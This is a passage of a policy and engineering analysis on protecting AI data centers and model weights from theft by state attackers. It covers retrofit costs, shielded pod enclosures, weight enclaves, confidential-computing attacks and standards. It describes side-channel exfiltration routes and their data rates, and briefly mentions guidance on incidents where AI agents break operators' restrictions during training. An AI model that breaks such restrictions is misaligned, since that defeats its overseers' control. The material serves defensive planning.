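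The evidence on speed is clearer. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) put accreditation alone at 12 to 18 months and predicted that this would double as more owners applied. An AI company that accredits its own hall would avoid the government's queue but would still have to design the work, order the parts and find builders. Government experience therefore supports the Task Force's point that owners can't do this on short notice. It offers much less support for the idea that old buildings can't be upgraded at all, because Homeland Security's 204 rooms include any that it had to upgrade.

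### Converting an office and converting a data hall

Area Development puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot, and Bisnow reports that construction frequently exceeds $500 per square foot. Fisher says a SCIF costs several times as much as ordinary office space. Some of the cost comes from the rules. Slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, cite an industry study that put the average cost of a SCIF 24.2 percent higher under ICD 705 than under the rules it replaced.

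These figures are already largely conversion costs, because they mostly describe rooms that contractors fit into existing offices. Bisnow reports that builders can do the necessary hardening in most modern office buildings. Upgrading a room that is already a SCIF can be harder than starting with an empty floor. Area Development expected some owners to demolish the interior down to the bare shell to add radio shielding, and Bryan Construction warns of a "complete gut rebuild." Stolley and colleagues conclude that a retrofit may cost more than rebuilding. It could cost more because the owner pays for demolition as well as construction. But none of these sources compares upgrading a room with building the same room new, and Bryan Construction benefits if owners hire builders early.

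Contractors often have to move out of a secure room (SCIF) while it is renovated, and Stolley and colleagues expect that the work won't be possible while people occupy it. A company can rent another SCIF for its analysts to use for six months, and a small industry now supplies these rooms. Nooks runs shared SCIFs near Washington and in Colorado and was building a third in California. But a data center's owner can't easily rent 30 megawatts of power and liquid cooling for 300 racks, and even another data center with enough space would need its own secure hall.

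Security construction adds relatively little to the cost of a data hall because the power supply and cooling are so expensive, whereas an office SCIF can cost more than the room it replaces. At $1,000 per square foot, converting the 30,000-square-foot hall would cost $30 million, equal to the cost of leaving its chips idle for two months. The price per square foot would probably be lower, since Bryan Construction notes that it falls as projects get larger, though a welded steel shield could raise it again. By Epoch AI's figures, the hall's share of the site's cost, excluding computing hardware, is about $420 million, or $14,000 per square foot.

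This makes it possible to estimate when a new hall is cheaper. Suppose security work costs $30 million in a new hall and twice that in an old one, and that moving the racks to the new hall would idle them for a month, at a cost of $15 million. A new hall with its own power and cooling plant costs $420 million more. The upgrade is cheaper as long as it idles the old hall for fewer than $m$ months, where

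$$60 + 15m = 420 + 30 + 15, \quad \text{so } m = 27.$$

No reasonable upgrade would take that long. But if the owner can connect the new hall to the existing chillers and substations, and the building then costs only, say, $100 million, the equation gives $m$ of about 5.7. A new hall would be the better choice if the upgrade took most of a year.

Building the new shell can take two years, and the owner may also have to wait for a separate grid connection. Until then, the old hall keeps running without the new protections. A company can accept this delay if it has two years' notice, but if it needs the hall secured within six months, it has to stop the machines or settle for protections that it can fit around them.

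## Which upgrades could still work?

A company with a finished data hall can start by aiming for a security level below SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls to protect against organized criminals and disloyal employees, which companies can adopt in stages over six to 12 months. SL5 is much harder, partly because lining a whole hall with shielding could idle the chips for months. A design that leaves the hall's floor and roof unchanged offers the best argument against the Task Force's claim that owners can't make this upgrade on short notice.

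### Metal boxes around the pods

MIRI proposes enclosing each pod of eight racks in a sheet-metal box. Under the proposal, treaty inspectors would tap the cables between AI chips. The box has to close every other route, because the taps are useless if data can bypass them.

| Route out of the pod | Defense in MIRI's design |
|---|---|
| Radio | A metal box whose openings bend through at least two right angles, a jammer inside it, and antennas that listen for unexpected signals |
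| Power cables | A filter on each cable, plus a device that adds noise and listens beneath it |
| Coolant | Grounded pipes, and a clear tank in which the water falls through air |
| Sound and vibration | Metal sheets and air gaps between racks, soft mounts underneath |
| Optical fiber | Equipment at the box wall that converts light to electricity and back, so no light from inside gets out |
| Drilling from below | A glass plate under each rack that shatters when someone drills into it |
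| Hidden devices | Surprise inspections, X-rays, and taking apart a random sample of machines |

The falling water breaks the continuous column that would otherwise carry sound or voltage out of the pod. The tank is clear so that nobody can hide a cable in it.

The jammer fills the box with radio noise that only the inspectors can predict. Their sensors can take readings during brief pauses in the noise or subtract the known noise while the jammer keeps running. Ordinary radios have removed 39 dB of noise this way. On the power cables, MIRI expects the same approach to cut the leak to tens of bits per second per cable, compared with about 10,000 with a filter alone.

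The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the target for the whole design. To hold a radio band one gigahertz wide to 1 kbps, the ratio of signal to noise must satisfy

$$\frac{S}{N} \leq 2^{C/B} - 1 = 2^{0.000001} - 1 \approx 7 \times 10^{-7},$$

which puts the signal 62 dB below the noise. The metal and the jammer share that burden, so the box can be much cruder than a 100 dB enclosure.

MIRI estimates that the materials cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of its eight racks. For the hypothetical 300-rack hall, that is $1.3 million to $5.7 million for 38 boxes. The estimate leaves out guards, inspections and idle time. If each pod stops for two weeks, which is a guess, the idle chips would cost about $185,000 per pod, or $7 million for the hall. Materials and idle time together would cost less than $13 million, or 1.4 percent of the price of the hall's hardware.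 Crews working on ten pods at a time would finish in about eight weeks, within the Task Force's six months, if the owner had stocked the filters in advance.

On these figures, the claim that owners can't retrofit at short notice looks too strong for shielding. But the figures depend on a design that nobody has built. The design came from a three-week survey of published research, and MIRI says the parties to a treaty would want to build a prototype and attack it first. The price of the power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers make them mostly by hand to order. MIRI suggests that anyone in a hurry should first deal with leaks from radio waves and power cables, which need no planted hardware, and add the other layers later.

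### When the opponent is a thief

MIRI assumes an opponent that would lose by being caught even once, such as a government breaking a treaty. A foreign intelligence service stealing from a company risks less. If guards find one of its devices, it can plant another, and it may never face consequences for the first.

Guards can still limit a theft even if they find the device late, because it sends out the model's weights slowly. At 5 kbps, it would send 1.6 gigabytes in a month, or about 2 percent of a 70-gigabyte model, which is probably worth little by itself.

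The tolerated leak is a more serious limit. Treaty inspectors can ignore a few kilobits per second because that is almost useless for running secret training, but it is enough to leak an encryption key. MIRI also leaves very slow routes open on purpose, such as the magnetic one, which could carry a 256-bit key through a metal cage in about six seconds. The receiver has to be within a meter or two, so the hall's guards and escorts matter more than the metal. A company that relies on boxes would still want the small 100 dB room for its master keys.

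MIRI's calculation multiplies the effect of the metal by the effect of the jammer, which is right when one pod is signaling to another, because the receiving pod has its own jammer. The multiplication doesn't hold for a thief whose receiver is outdoors, because the metal weakens the jammer's noise on its way out about as much as it weakens the stolen signal. The thief therefore faces only the stronger of the two defenses. Placing a jammer outdoors would restore the combined effect but would interfere with other people's radios, and MIRI doesn't address the law on jamming. An owner worried about theft should therefore choose a box that is good enough without the jammer.

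Other parts of the problem are easier for a company defending its own models than for treaty inspectors, who have to protect their equipment from the data center's owner. The company owns the machines, so it can open any rack and remove any suspicious part. If it trusts the rest of the hall, it also needs to convert the light only on fibers that leave the hall. Converting the light on every link costs little for pods that only run finished models, but a pod used for training needs hundreds of converters, which MIRI estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price.

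The boxes don't protect against sabotage of the power or cooling, and they add filters and tanks that can fail. They also depend on the existing site. MIRI assumes the site has guards, fences and cameras, and a box can't be installed where the aisle is too narrow.

### A weight enclave inside an ordinary hall

The owner doesn't have to box every pod if only a few hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call such a group a Weight Enclave, an isolated set of machines with direct access to the company's most protected models. Only software the company has tested and signed may run on these machines, and nobody may write code interactively on them. Researchers and AI systems run their experiments elsewhere.

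An enclave can be small. According to MIRI, one modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest frontier model, so a pod of eight racks can run such a model with capacity to spare. That pod would fit in a room the size of the 30-by-40-foot office used for comparison earlier.

| | Whole hall | Room for one pod |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 300 | 8 |
| Walls, floor and ceiling to shield | 77,500 sq ft | 3,800 sq ft |
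| Power openings | 28 busways | 2 small busways |
| Cooling water openings | 10 pipes | 4 pipes |
| Points to test along the seams | 1,550 | 76 |
| Cost of a month's idle time | $15 million | $400,000 |

At this scale, even problems that would otherwise be permanent are easier to solve. A crew can break up and re-pour the slab under a storeroom, and the owner can choose the corner of the campus farthest from the road.

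The enclave also needs the SL5 Standard's hardware limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where it isn't. Whether it is depends on the use. Suppose each chip writes 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes 18 bits. The time for the normal output to add up to the size of a one-terabyte model is

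$$t = \frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{\text{chips} \times 1{,}000 \times 18\ \text{bits per second}}.$$

$t$ is about nine days for the 576 chips in a pod and under six hours for all 21,600 chips in the hall. To make a thief need at least a year, an owner would have to let out at most one in 41 of the pod's tokens. That limit rules out most customer service, but it could suit automated research, where people read only the results. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning a model writes before its answer, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a plan for a less capable model to carry out.

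The SL5 Standard makes this route harder because its Red Zones include every machine networked to the enclave. The company must therefore either secure the machines that receive the answers as well or carry the answers out on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues also count a model's outputs among the things to protect, because a rival can train a copy on them. They haven't settled how isolated an enclave must be, so a room built now may later fall short.

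A new room doesn't move the building away from the road or separate its chillers from those of other tenants. It also leaves large training runs in the unprotected hall, because one pod is far too small for them.

### What encryption on the chip can replace

Some upgrades come with the machines, such as confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated while a computer works on it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the features of Intel's processors and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips together protect model weights in the processor, on the link to the AI chip, in that chip's memory and on the links between chips, and the server's operating system never has the encryption keys.

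The owner can then trust fewer people. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to a similar system for AMD processors, treats both server administrators and technicians who handle switched-off machines as untrusted. A stolen backup drive or a corrupt administrator becomes much less dangerous, and the owner can save the most thorough vetting for people who can touch a running server.

This protection does not extend to people who can physically tamper with the server. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets from protected memory by fitting a device inside a running server. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports that such a device can cost under $1,000 and that Intel and AMD's security advisories exclude this kind of attack from what their products are meant to stop. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not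 to tamper with it, and argues that the new attacks confirm the reasons for this choice. Researchers who build on these chips often exclude physical attacks too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models that run on NVIDIA's H100 chips, excludes them along with attempts to shut the service down.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both 2025 attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can fix. It notes that the attacks require physical access to the machine, so a well-guarded data center resists them better. The encryption therefore depends on the locks and guards that an owner might hope to save money on. The chip's signed report can't show that a machine is well guarded, because, according to *Proof of Cloud*, it contains no evidence about where the machine is or who can reach it. *Proof of Cloud* proposes linking the report to a certificate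 from the data center, but the certificate is only as reliable as the site's security.

Anthropic describes confidential inference, its name for running models on encrypted data in this way, as "one component" of its efforts to protect its weights. That seems right, because encryption can replace some vetting and some protection of cables but not the outer wall, the escorts or the shielding. The chip still has to decrypt the weights to use them, and it gives off signals while it does so.

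*AI Security Priorities* (2026) judges that confidential computing was not built to withstand a long attack by a very capable opponent. It proposes a secure weight module instead, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations itself, with no general-purpose software and only a few permitted commands. If someone built one, an owner could install it in an old hall as easily as any other rack. But it is still a proposal, and it can't be added to Blackwell chips a company already has.

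### A separate building for running models

A company can move its sensitive work out of the old hall instead of strengthening the hall. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Requests come in through one diode and answers leave through another, but nobody can use the incoming link to take anything out.

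The rules for passing data between the parts are simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that they meet their specification. This is much harder for ordinary data center software, which has millions of lines of code and keeps changing. RAND's team therefore leaves out every feature the facility doesn't need, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, show how a team can arrive at such a design. Comer works at RAND, and their slides from March describe similar choices. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps in the data center's work and cut the unnecessary ones. What remained was a sort of factory:

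- It works in batches and tolerates delays and interruptions.
- Its software is fixed and it has no network connection.
- The design is custom-made for a single purpose.
- Staff restrict what comes in, and few people work on site.

They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside." This is the most direct challenge to boxes and enclaves, because it implies that an ordinary hall has too many functions for its owner to secure with added controls. The slides give no evidence for this, but it fits the calculation on outgoing data above, where most of the difficulty came from having to serve many users quickly.

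RAND says the operating limits make such a facility unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A customer chatbot couldn't run there. RAND also says builders could create such a facility today with proven technology, but it asks for detailed design and prototypes first. Its confidence is therefore based on the parts rather than on a working building.

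A new building for 20 racks need not be expensive. It would draw about two megawatts, and by Epoch AI's figures, the power, cooling and structure for that load cost $28 million. If security tripled that, the total would be $84 million, less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the 300-rack hall. A small building is also easier to place on a good plot, and a few dozen vetted workers could build it. This is the only route that can avoid a bad site or an undocumented slab, because it starts on new ground.

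This approach doesn't solve the problem of securing training. It needs fixed software, intermittent operation and a nearly empty building, but a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data constantly while engineers fix faults and change the software. New training data also has to come in, and an attacker can hide harmful material in it. *CloakLM* (2026), a software defense for weights in use, starts with inference partly because the weights stay the same over millions of requests, and leaves training to later work. It notes, though, that training clusters tend to be more uniform and more tightly controlled, which should make the hall itself easier to guard.

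The bigger problem is that a model exists in the training hall before it reaches the secure one, so a thief can steal it there first, and a saboteur can spoil a training run without entering the new building. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest spreading training over several secure sites, with couriers carrying encrypted drives between them once a day to synchronize the copies of the model. They mention this only for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and it would need methods quite different from current practice. Until someone shows that it works, a company that wants its training protected has to secure the training hall itself.

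### Leaving room for a later conversion

An owner who is still designing a hall can include only the few security measures that would be very expensive to add later. This is cheaper than either securing the hall fully or ignoring security.

The clearest example is the steel under the racks. Covering the whole 30,000-square-foot floor with a three-millimeter sheet before the racks arrive takes about 65 metric tons of steel, which costs about $55,000 at the top of the price range MIRI quotes. Welding it takes about 120 working days, or $120,000 at an assumed $1,000 a day. Moving the racks to do the same job later could cost $60 million in idle time, so the sheet is worth laying early if there is more than about one chance in 300 that the hall will ever need it.

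| Done during construction | Difficulty it avoids later |
|---|---|
| Steel sheet on the slab | Moving every rack |
| Roof strong enough for another 5 pounds per square foot | Adding columns among the racks |
| Pipes and busways hung from a few heavy beams | Sealing hundreds of rods through a metal ceiling |
| Aisles one foot wider, using about 2 percent of the floor | Dismantling enclosures to replace a rack |
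| Nonconducting sections in the coolant pipes | About $7 million of idle time |
| A removable length of busway where each filter will go | Rebuilding the busways |
| Empty floor space in front of each door | Having no room for a vestibule |
| A separate plant room for pumps and switchgear | Rerouting the coolant, or escorting repair crews for good |

The other items are harder to price, but most are changes to the design drawings. Together they would reduce a conversion to installing filters, panels, doors and alarms, and then testing. That could be done within six months if the owner already had the parts and enough vetted staff. The owner gives up some of the savings that IAPS expects from installing security features at the outset, but spends very little on a hall that may never hold protected weights.

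This is close to what the Task Force asks for, so the disagreement with supporters of retrofits is mostly about how much work must come before the decision. A steel floor and spare filters serve the same purpose for a new hall as a warehouse of boxes would for an old one.

Reserved space can't make up for a badly chosen plot or for missing records of who poured the slab.

### Working when the hardware changes

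In a finished hall, opening the floor costs least when operators are already replacing the racks. Crews can weld steel under each row before the new racks arrive.

Owners have strong commercial reasons to replace their racks. VentureBeat reports that a rack of NVIDIA's Rubin chips provides 3.6 exaflops of computing power for inference, compared with 1.44 for the previous generation, Blackwell. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) On that measure, 120 new racks do the work of 300 old ones. If the power and cooling can support the denser racks, an owner could install those 120 first, keep the hall's output level, and line the other 60 percent of the floor while it is empty. Few companies in a race would leave that space unused, since each month's delay in installing another 180 racks costs money, but the work no longer requires a complete shutdown.

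The new chips may also be better protected. VentureBeat describes Rubin's encryption as covering a whole rack. A buyer should ask whether NVIDIA's security promises for Rubin cover an attacker with tools and physical access, because its promises for Blackwell don't.

The weakness of this route is timing. If owners keep chips for three to five years, a hall filled in 2024 is due for new ones between 2027 and 2029, which fits the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. A hall filled this month is due between late 2029 and late 2031, so its owner would have to replace the chips early or go several years without the protections.

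Replacing hardware also can't change the building's distance from the road or how its walls were built. Chip makers settle security features years ahead, so an owner who expects to refit a hall in 2029 needs to discuss requirements with suppliers now.

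## Do rules and commercial incentives lead developers to build this way?

No federal rule seems to require a private AI data center to withstand a foreign intelligence service. A developer can use unvetted crews to build a hall with a thin roof and no shielding, fill it with a billion dollars' worth of chips, and train a frontier model there without breaking the law. Stronger security has to come from the developer's customers, its own view of the risk, or standards it chooses to follow.

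### What the law requires

Federal law reaches data centers mainly through their foreign connections. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers from November, covers the main requirements:

- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review some foreign stakes in data center businesses, and foreign purchases or leases of land near certain military sites.
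- A Justice Department program restricts arrangements with suppliers, employees and investors that could give "countries of concern" access to certain data.
- Export controls limit who may use advanced chips, so owners have to check their tenants and cloud customers.
- An executive order on the bulk power system can cover some foreign electrical equipment, depending on decisions by the Department of Energy.

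The power order might affect a large Chinese-made transformer, but it excludes local distribution facilities. These rules influence who pays for, supplies and uses a site, but not how developers build it. WilmerHale advises developers to protect exposed cooling equipment and vet contractors, but developers don't have to follow this advice.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but lets them choose the method. Developers that do government work face stricter duties, such as the SCIF rules, which don't apply to developers with only commercial customers.

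### Standards that are still drafts

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. On July 27, 2026, NIST published its draft threat analysis, SP 800-239, and took comments until September 25. No final version seems to have appeared.

The NIST draft covers the computing environment, meaning how people and programs reach, manage and run the machines and their storage. NIST leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, which therefore has to cover nearly everything an owner must settle before or during construction. A short passage in the draft recommends building security in from the beginning, partly because doing so "lowers remediation costs," but it gives no figures or examples. Private organizations can choose whether to use the draft.

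Two of the draft's points do affect site design. NIST suggests that some high-security data centers could limit how fast data enters and leaves, which resembles the hardware limit in the SL5 Standard. It also warns that companies that train one model across several data centers expose their internal networks to public infrastructure. An owner who spreads out a campus to survive bombs has to protect the cables between its parts.

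Bennett Tomlinson, one of the draft's two writers, works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is planning a broader framework. The agenda for NIST's July workshop lists his talk, "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework," and a working group on facilities that covered construction and physical security. The framework doesn't seem to be public, so developers can't design to it yet.

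Jair Aguirre of RAND was due to present its SL3 standard at the same workshop. The standard is ready to use, but it is voluntary and isn't meant to stop the leading state hacking groups.

IAPS recommends developing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and moving up to protection against state attackers. That order suits software and guards, which an owner can improve every year, but it suits buildings less well. A hall that meets an SL3-type baseline in 2027 may have a site, slab and roof that its owner can't later upgrade to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with whatever takes longest to build.

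The standards that companies already use don't fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most common ones, including NIST's general catalogue, the international standard ISO 27001 and the SOC 2 audits that many cloud customers ask for, with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that they were effective for their original purposes but were not designed for AI training. Operators have to treat an AI site like any other data center or improvise their own controls.

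Improvised controls are also hard to sell. A developer who spends $30 million shielding a hall can't easily prove to a customer that it is safer than the hall next door. IAPS argues that a common standard would let companies demonstrate their security to investors, insurers and customers. Lava Labs' list of the ten main risks in AI infrastructure, described in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, includes gaps in certification and in what providers disclose. Without a certificate they trust, buyers favor speed and price, which they can easily see.

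### What has come out since October 2026

New federal guidance has focused on how AI systems behave. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' restrictions during training or testing. (A recent executive order told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence.") NIST's next planned guidance is also about incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An executive order from June, discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities that does not cover the data centers housing the models.

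Congress has come closer to regulating the building itself, but only on military land. The House version of the 2027 defense bill would stop companies that lease such land from installing data center equipment with certain foreign-made circuit boards and chips. The Army warned that this could put more than $1.3 billion of private investment at risk, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The House's defense spending bill would also require scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations, according to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026).

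Neither provision is a safe basis for planning. In July, the Senate failed to open debate on its defense bill (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*), and negotiators were still working on a final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may act before Congress does (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

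Another proposal would make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, writes that this would give the industry access to federal services and resources. That would help owners who want advice, but it wouldn't set a construction standard either.

### What a month is worth to a developer

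xAI says it got the first phase of its Colossus site running in 122 days in 2024 by fitting out an existing factory in Memphis. OpenAI's Abilene campus takes about two years. A power filter for a shielded room can take up to a year to arrive, three times as long as xAI says its first phase took.

Figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, can be used to estimate the cost of delay. Building a data center around NVIDIA's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip in 2024, or $11,250 a year for each chip when spread over four years. Electricity adds only about 5 percent. The hypothetical 300-rack hall, with its 21,600 chips, would then cost $243 million a year, or about $20 million a month, whether or not anyone was using it.

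That is a little more than the $15 million estimated earlier. The revenue at stake is probably higher than either figure, since buyers expect chips to earn more than they cost. A developer who adds a month to the schedule to get a shield right therefore gives up roughly half the price of the shield.

### A break-even rule

Building protection in pays when its extra cost is less than the probability of needing it times the later cost of adding it:

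$$C < p\,(U + S)$$

$C$ is the extra cost during construction, $p$ is the probability that the hall will need the protection, $U$ is the cost of the later upgrade work, and $S$ is the cost of shutting down during that work.

In the hypothetical hall, security work costs $30 million during construction. Adding it afterward costs $60 million plus a four-month shutdown at $15 million a month, or $120 million in total. Building it in therefore saves money on average if $p$ is above 30/120, or 25 percent. A developer who thinks $p$ is 10 percent should wait.

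| Assumption | Cost now | Later cost | Probability at which building in starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $30 million | $120 million | 25% |
| Building in delays the opening by one month | $45 million | $120 million | 38% |
| Building in delays the opening by three months | $75 million | $120 million | 63% |
| The upgrade shuts the hall for one month | $30 million | $75 million | 40% |
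| The upgrade shuts the hall for eight months | $30 million | $180 million | 17% |
| MIRI's pod boxes work as estimated | $30 million | $13 million | Never |

The table covers much of the dispute over retrofits. If upgrades are slow and disruptive, even a fairly small probability of the threat justifies early work. If MIRI's metal boxes cost what MIRI estimates and protect as well as a full shield, spending $30 million up front would not make sense for an owner, however likely the threat.

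The rule also assumes that waiting has no cost except the upgrade. A state may not wait, though, and could steal the model while the crew is still ordering filters. If $q$ is the chance that it succeeds before the upgrade is finished and $L$ is the resulting loss, the rule becomes

$$C < p\,(U + S + qL).$$

### Whose losses count

The answer depends on who suffers the loss. Suppose the hall has a one in ten chance of needing protection and, if it does, a spy has a one in five chance of stealing the model before the upgrade is finished. The theft would cost the developer $300 million, more than the reported training cost of either GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, and would cost everyone else $5 billion. The $5 billion is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable figure for the loss to others.

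The developer could also take a middle course and spend, say, $3 million on a steel floor, a stronger roof and reserved space. This would cut the cost of the later conversion to $50 million in total and halve the time a spy has to act.

| What the developer builds | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone, developer included |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary hall | $18 million | $118 million |
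| An ordinary hall with preparations | $11 million | $61 million |
| A fully protected hall | $30 million | $30 million |

A developer that counts only its own losses should make only the preparations, and would choose full protection only if $p$ were above about 34 percent. If everyone's losses are counted, full protection is cheapest once $p$ passes about 5 percent. Between those two probabilities, a sensible company builds less protection than the public would want. IAPS predicts this underinvestment because private firms don't bear the harm that a breach does to national security and to their competitors.

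In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives an example in which the developer bears almost none of the loss. If a foreign state plants a back door in an AI system to use in a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Nevo led RAND's study of model weights, and the essay appeared in a collection of proposals from IFP.

The result for society depends on the table's assumption that a fully protected hall is never robbed. At one chance in ten, full protection is the better choice only if it cuts the spy's chance of success from 20 percent to below about 6 percent. Walls and shielding alone can't do that if the company's network is easy to break into. A steel shield is worth its cost to the public only if the company also has good defenses against hackers, so a developer with a weak network should fix that first.

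Competition is a separate reason to build less security. Nevo and IFP both argue that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't. This problem has a different remedy from harm to outsiders. A rule requiring every American laboratory to spend the same extra month on its halls would keep any of them from losing ground to another, without public money. It wouldn't keep them from losing ground to foreign laboratories.

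Companies have their own reasons to protect their models, but their published commitments have been modest. Nevo notes that under the version of Google DeepMind's safety framework he consulted, a model that could substantially help someone cause a mass casualty event would get SL2 protection, which RAND didn't design to stop crime syndicates or insiders. The company may have raised the required level since.

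The least certain number in the formula is $p$, and it is harder to estimate when companies don't disclose break-ins. IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to report them, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS wants the government to require or encourage such reports, which would warn other companies and let developers base $p$ on evidence rather than a guess.

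### The case for speed

A developer who reads the break-even table and decides to build quickly isn't being reckless. Nobody has publicly documented a state stealing a frontier model by planting a device in a data center's wall or picking up signals outside it. The published attacks on AI chips required close range and small models. Lava Labs ranks weak security in facility management systems sixth out of ten, behind threats to firmware, networks, tenant isolation, management systems and the supply chain. If those are the likelier routes of attack, early spending does more good defending them.

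Thefts like these seldom become public, though, and attackers do target buildings. WilmerHale cites an October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, in which the attackers warmed the shelves until shops had to throw food away. Data halls also depend on cooling controllers, and their contents cost far more.

The unsettled standards are a better argument for waiting. The SL5 Standard is at version 0.1, the government is revising its SCIF rules, and CAISI's framework is not out. Suppose a shield built today has only an even chance of meeting a future standard and is worthless if it doesn't. The expected benefit of building early then halves, and the developer's break-even probability in the simple case rises from 25 to 50 percent. This argument applies to expensive choices such as the strength of the shield, but hardly to land, aisle widths or photographs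 of the reinforcing steel, which would be useful under any likely standard.

The argument officials hear most often is that if the United States slows data center construction to add security, it may lose its lead over China in a technology that could change the balance of military power. A delay would therefore harm the public as well as developers. IFP, which favors both speed and security, notes that the state-owned Bank of China has committed $140 billion to China's AI industry.

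By the figures above, a one-month delay for full protection would cost the developer $45 million, while a hall with preparations only has an expected cost to everyone of $61 million. Full protection is therefore worthwhile unless the delay also costs the rest of the country more than $16 million per hall. Someone who thinks the race is close could easily believe it does. But a lead is worth less if a rival can copy the model, and IFP itself warns that faster construction achieves little if adversaries can easily steal the results.

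Security work doesn't always cause delay. If a site is waiting years for a grid connection or a transformer, a developer who starts the security design early can finish it and order the filters before the power arrives. The argument for putting speed first is strongest for sites like Colossus, where the owner moves into an existing building and the whole project takes a few months.

### Special compute zones and a national sprint

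In early 2025, IFP proposed that the government set up "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least five gigawatts on federal land, at retiring coal plants and in other places where power is available. To speed up construction, the government would issue permits faster and help finance new power plants. In return, companies would have to protect their hardware, networks, staff and supply chains against the most sophisticated attackers. Intelligence agencies would help by advising on designs, screening staff, tracking shipments and staging test break-ins.

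The main advantage of this bargain is its timing. A developer negotiates for land and permits while the plans are still on paper, when setbacks, separate plant rooms and steel floors are cheapest to add. At $30 million a hall, security would add about $1 billion to the $44 billion cost of a one-gigawatt campus, and getting a permit two months sooner would be worth about as much.

IFP's list of required standards is less convincing. It includes a Pentagon certification for defense contractors, the government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services and NIST's rules for cryptographic hardware, all of which mainly concern information systems. A company could meet them even if its building stood beside a public road and had an undocumented slab. IFP concedes that the list is incomplete, so it also wants the government to help directly with designs.

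Nevo proposes that the government create the option of SL5 over two to three years, without requiring anyone to use it, to avoid slowing AI development. For buildings, the government would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether existing facilities could be upgraded. It would then build small pilots that run models but don't pretrain them. In an emergency, these could house a model that turned out after training to be dangerous or strategically important. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories.

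This approach applies the break-even rule with the public as the buyer. The state pays in advance for a few protected halls because it would bear most of the loss, while companies keep building ordinary ones. But the pilot halls, like RAND's design for inference, would leave training unprotected.

### Objections to paying for it

The companies can afford to build in security. IFP says they have healthy balance sheets and plenty of cash, and by the estimate above, security would add a little over 2 percent to the price of a campus. A subsidy might therefore pay for measures that a legal requirement could have obtained at no cost to the government. Supporters of subsidies can answer that a requirement applies only in the United States, and that a developer who dislikes it can build in the Persian Gulf. The Army's warning about the House bill suggests that some developers will turn down projects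 with conditions they find too strict, at least on military land.

Faster permits also have drawbacks that don't appear in the federal budget. IFP would use the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry toward national defense, to give AI data centers priority for turbines and transformers, which would make other buyers wait longer. IFP also suggests that the government could waive environmental reviews, which it admits would break with current practice, and override state and local zoning if necessary. People who live near these sites may not accept this. Lau and colleagues cite a November exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

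Government ownership doesn't guarantee security either. IAPS, which wants more public involvement, acknowledges that attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Funding is also uncertain. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through a special budget procedure, and House appropriators called its reliance on that procedure "risky and uncoordinated," according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. They were objecting to how the administration wanted to fund its defense plans, not to secure data centers, and it is unclear whether any of the money would go to halls built to SL5.

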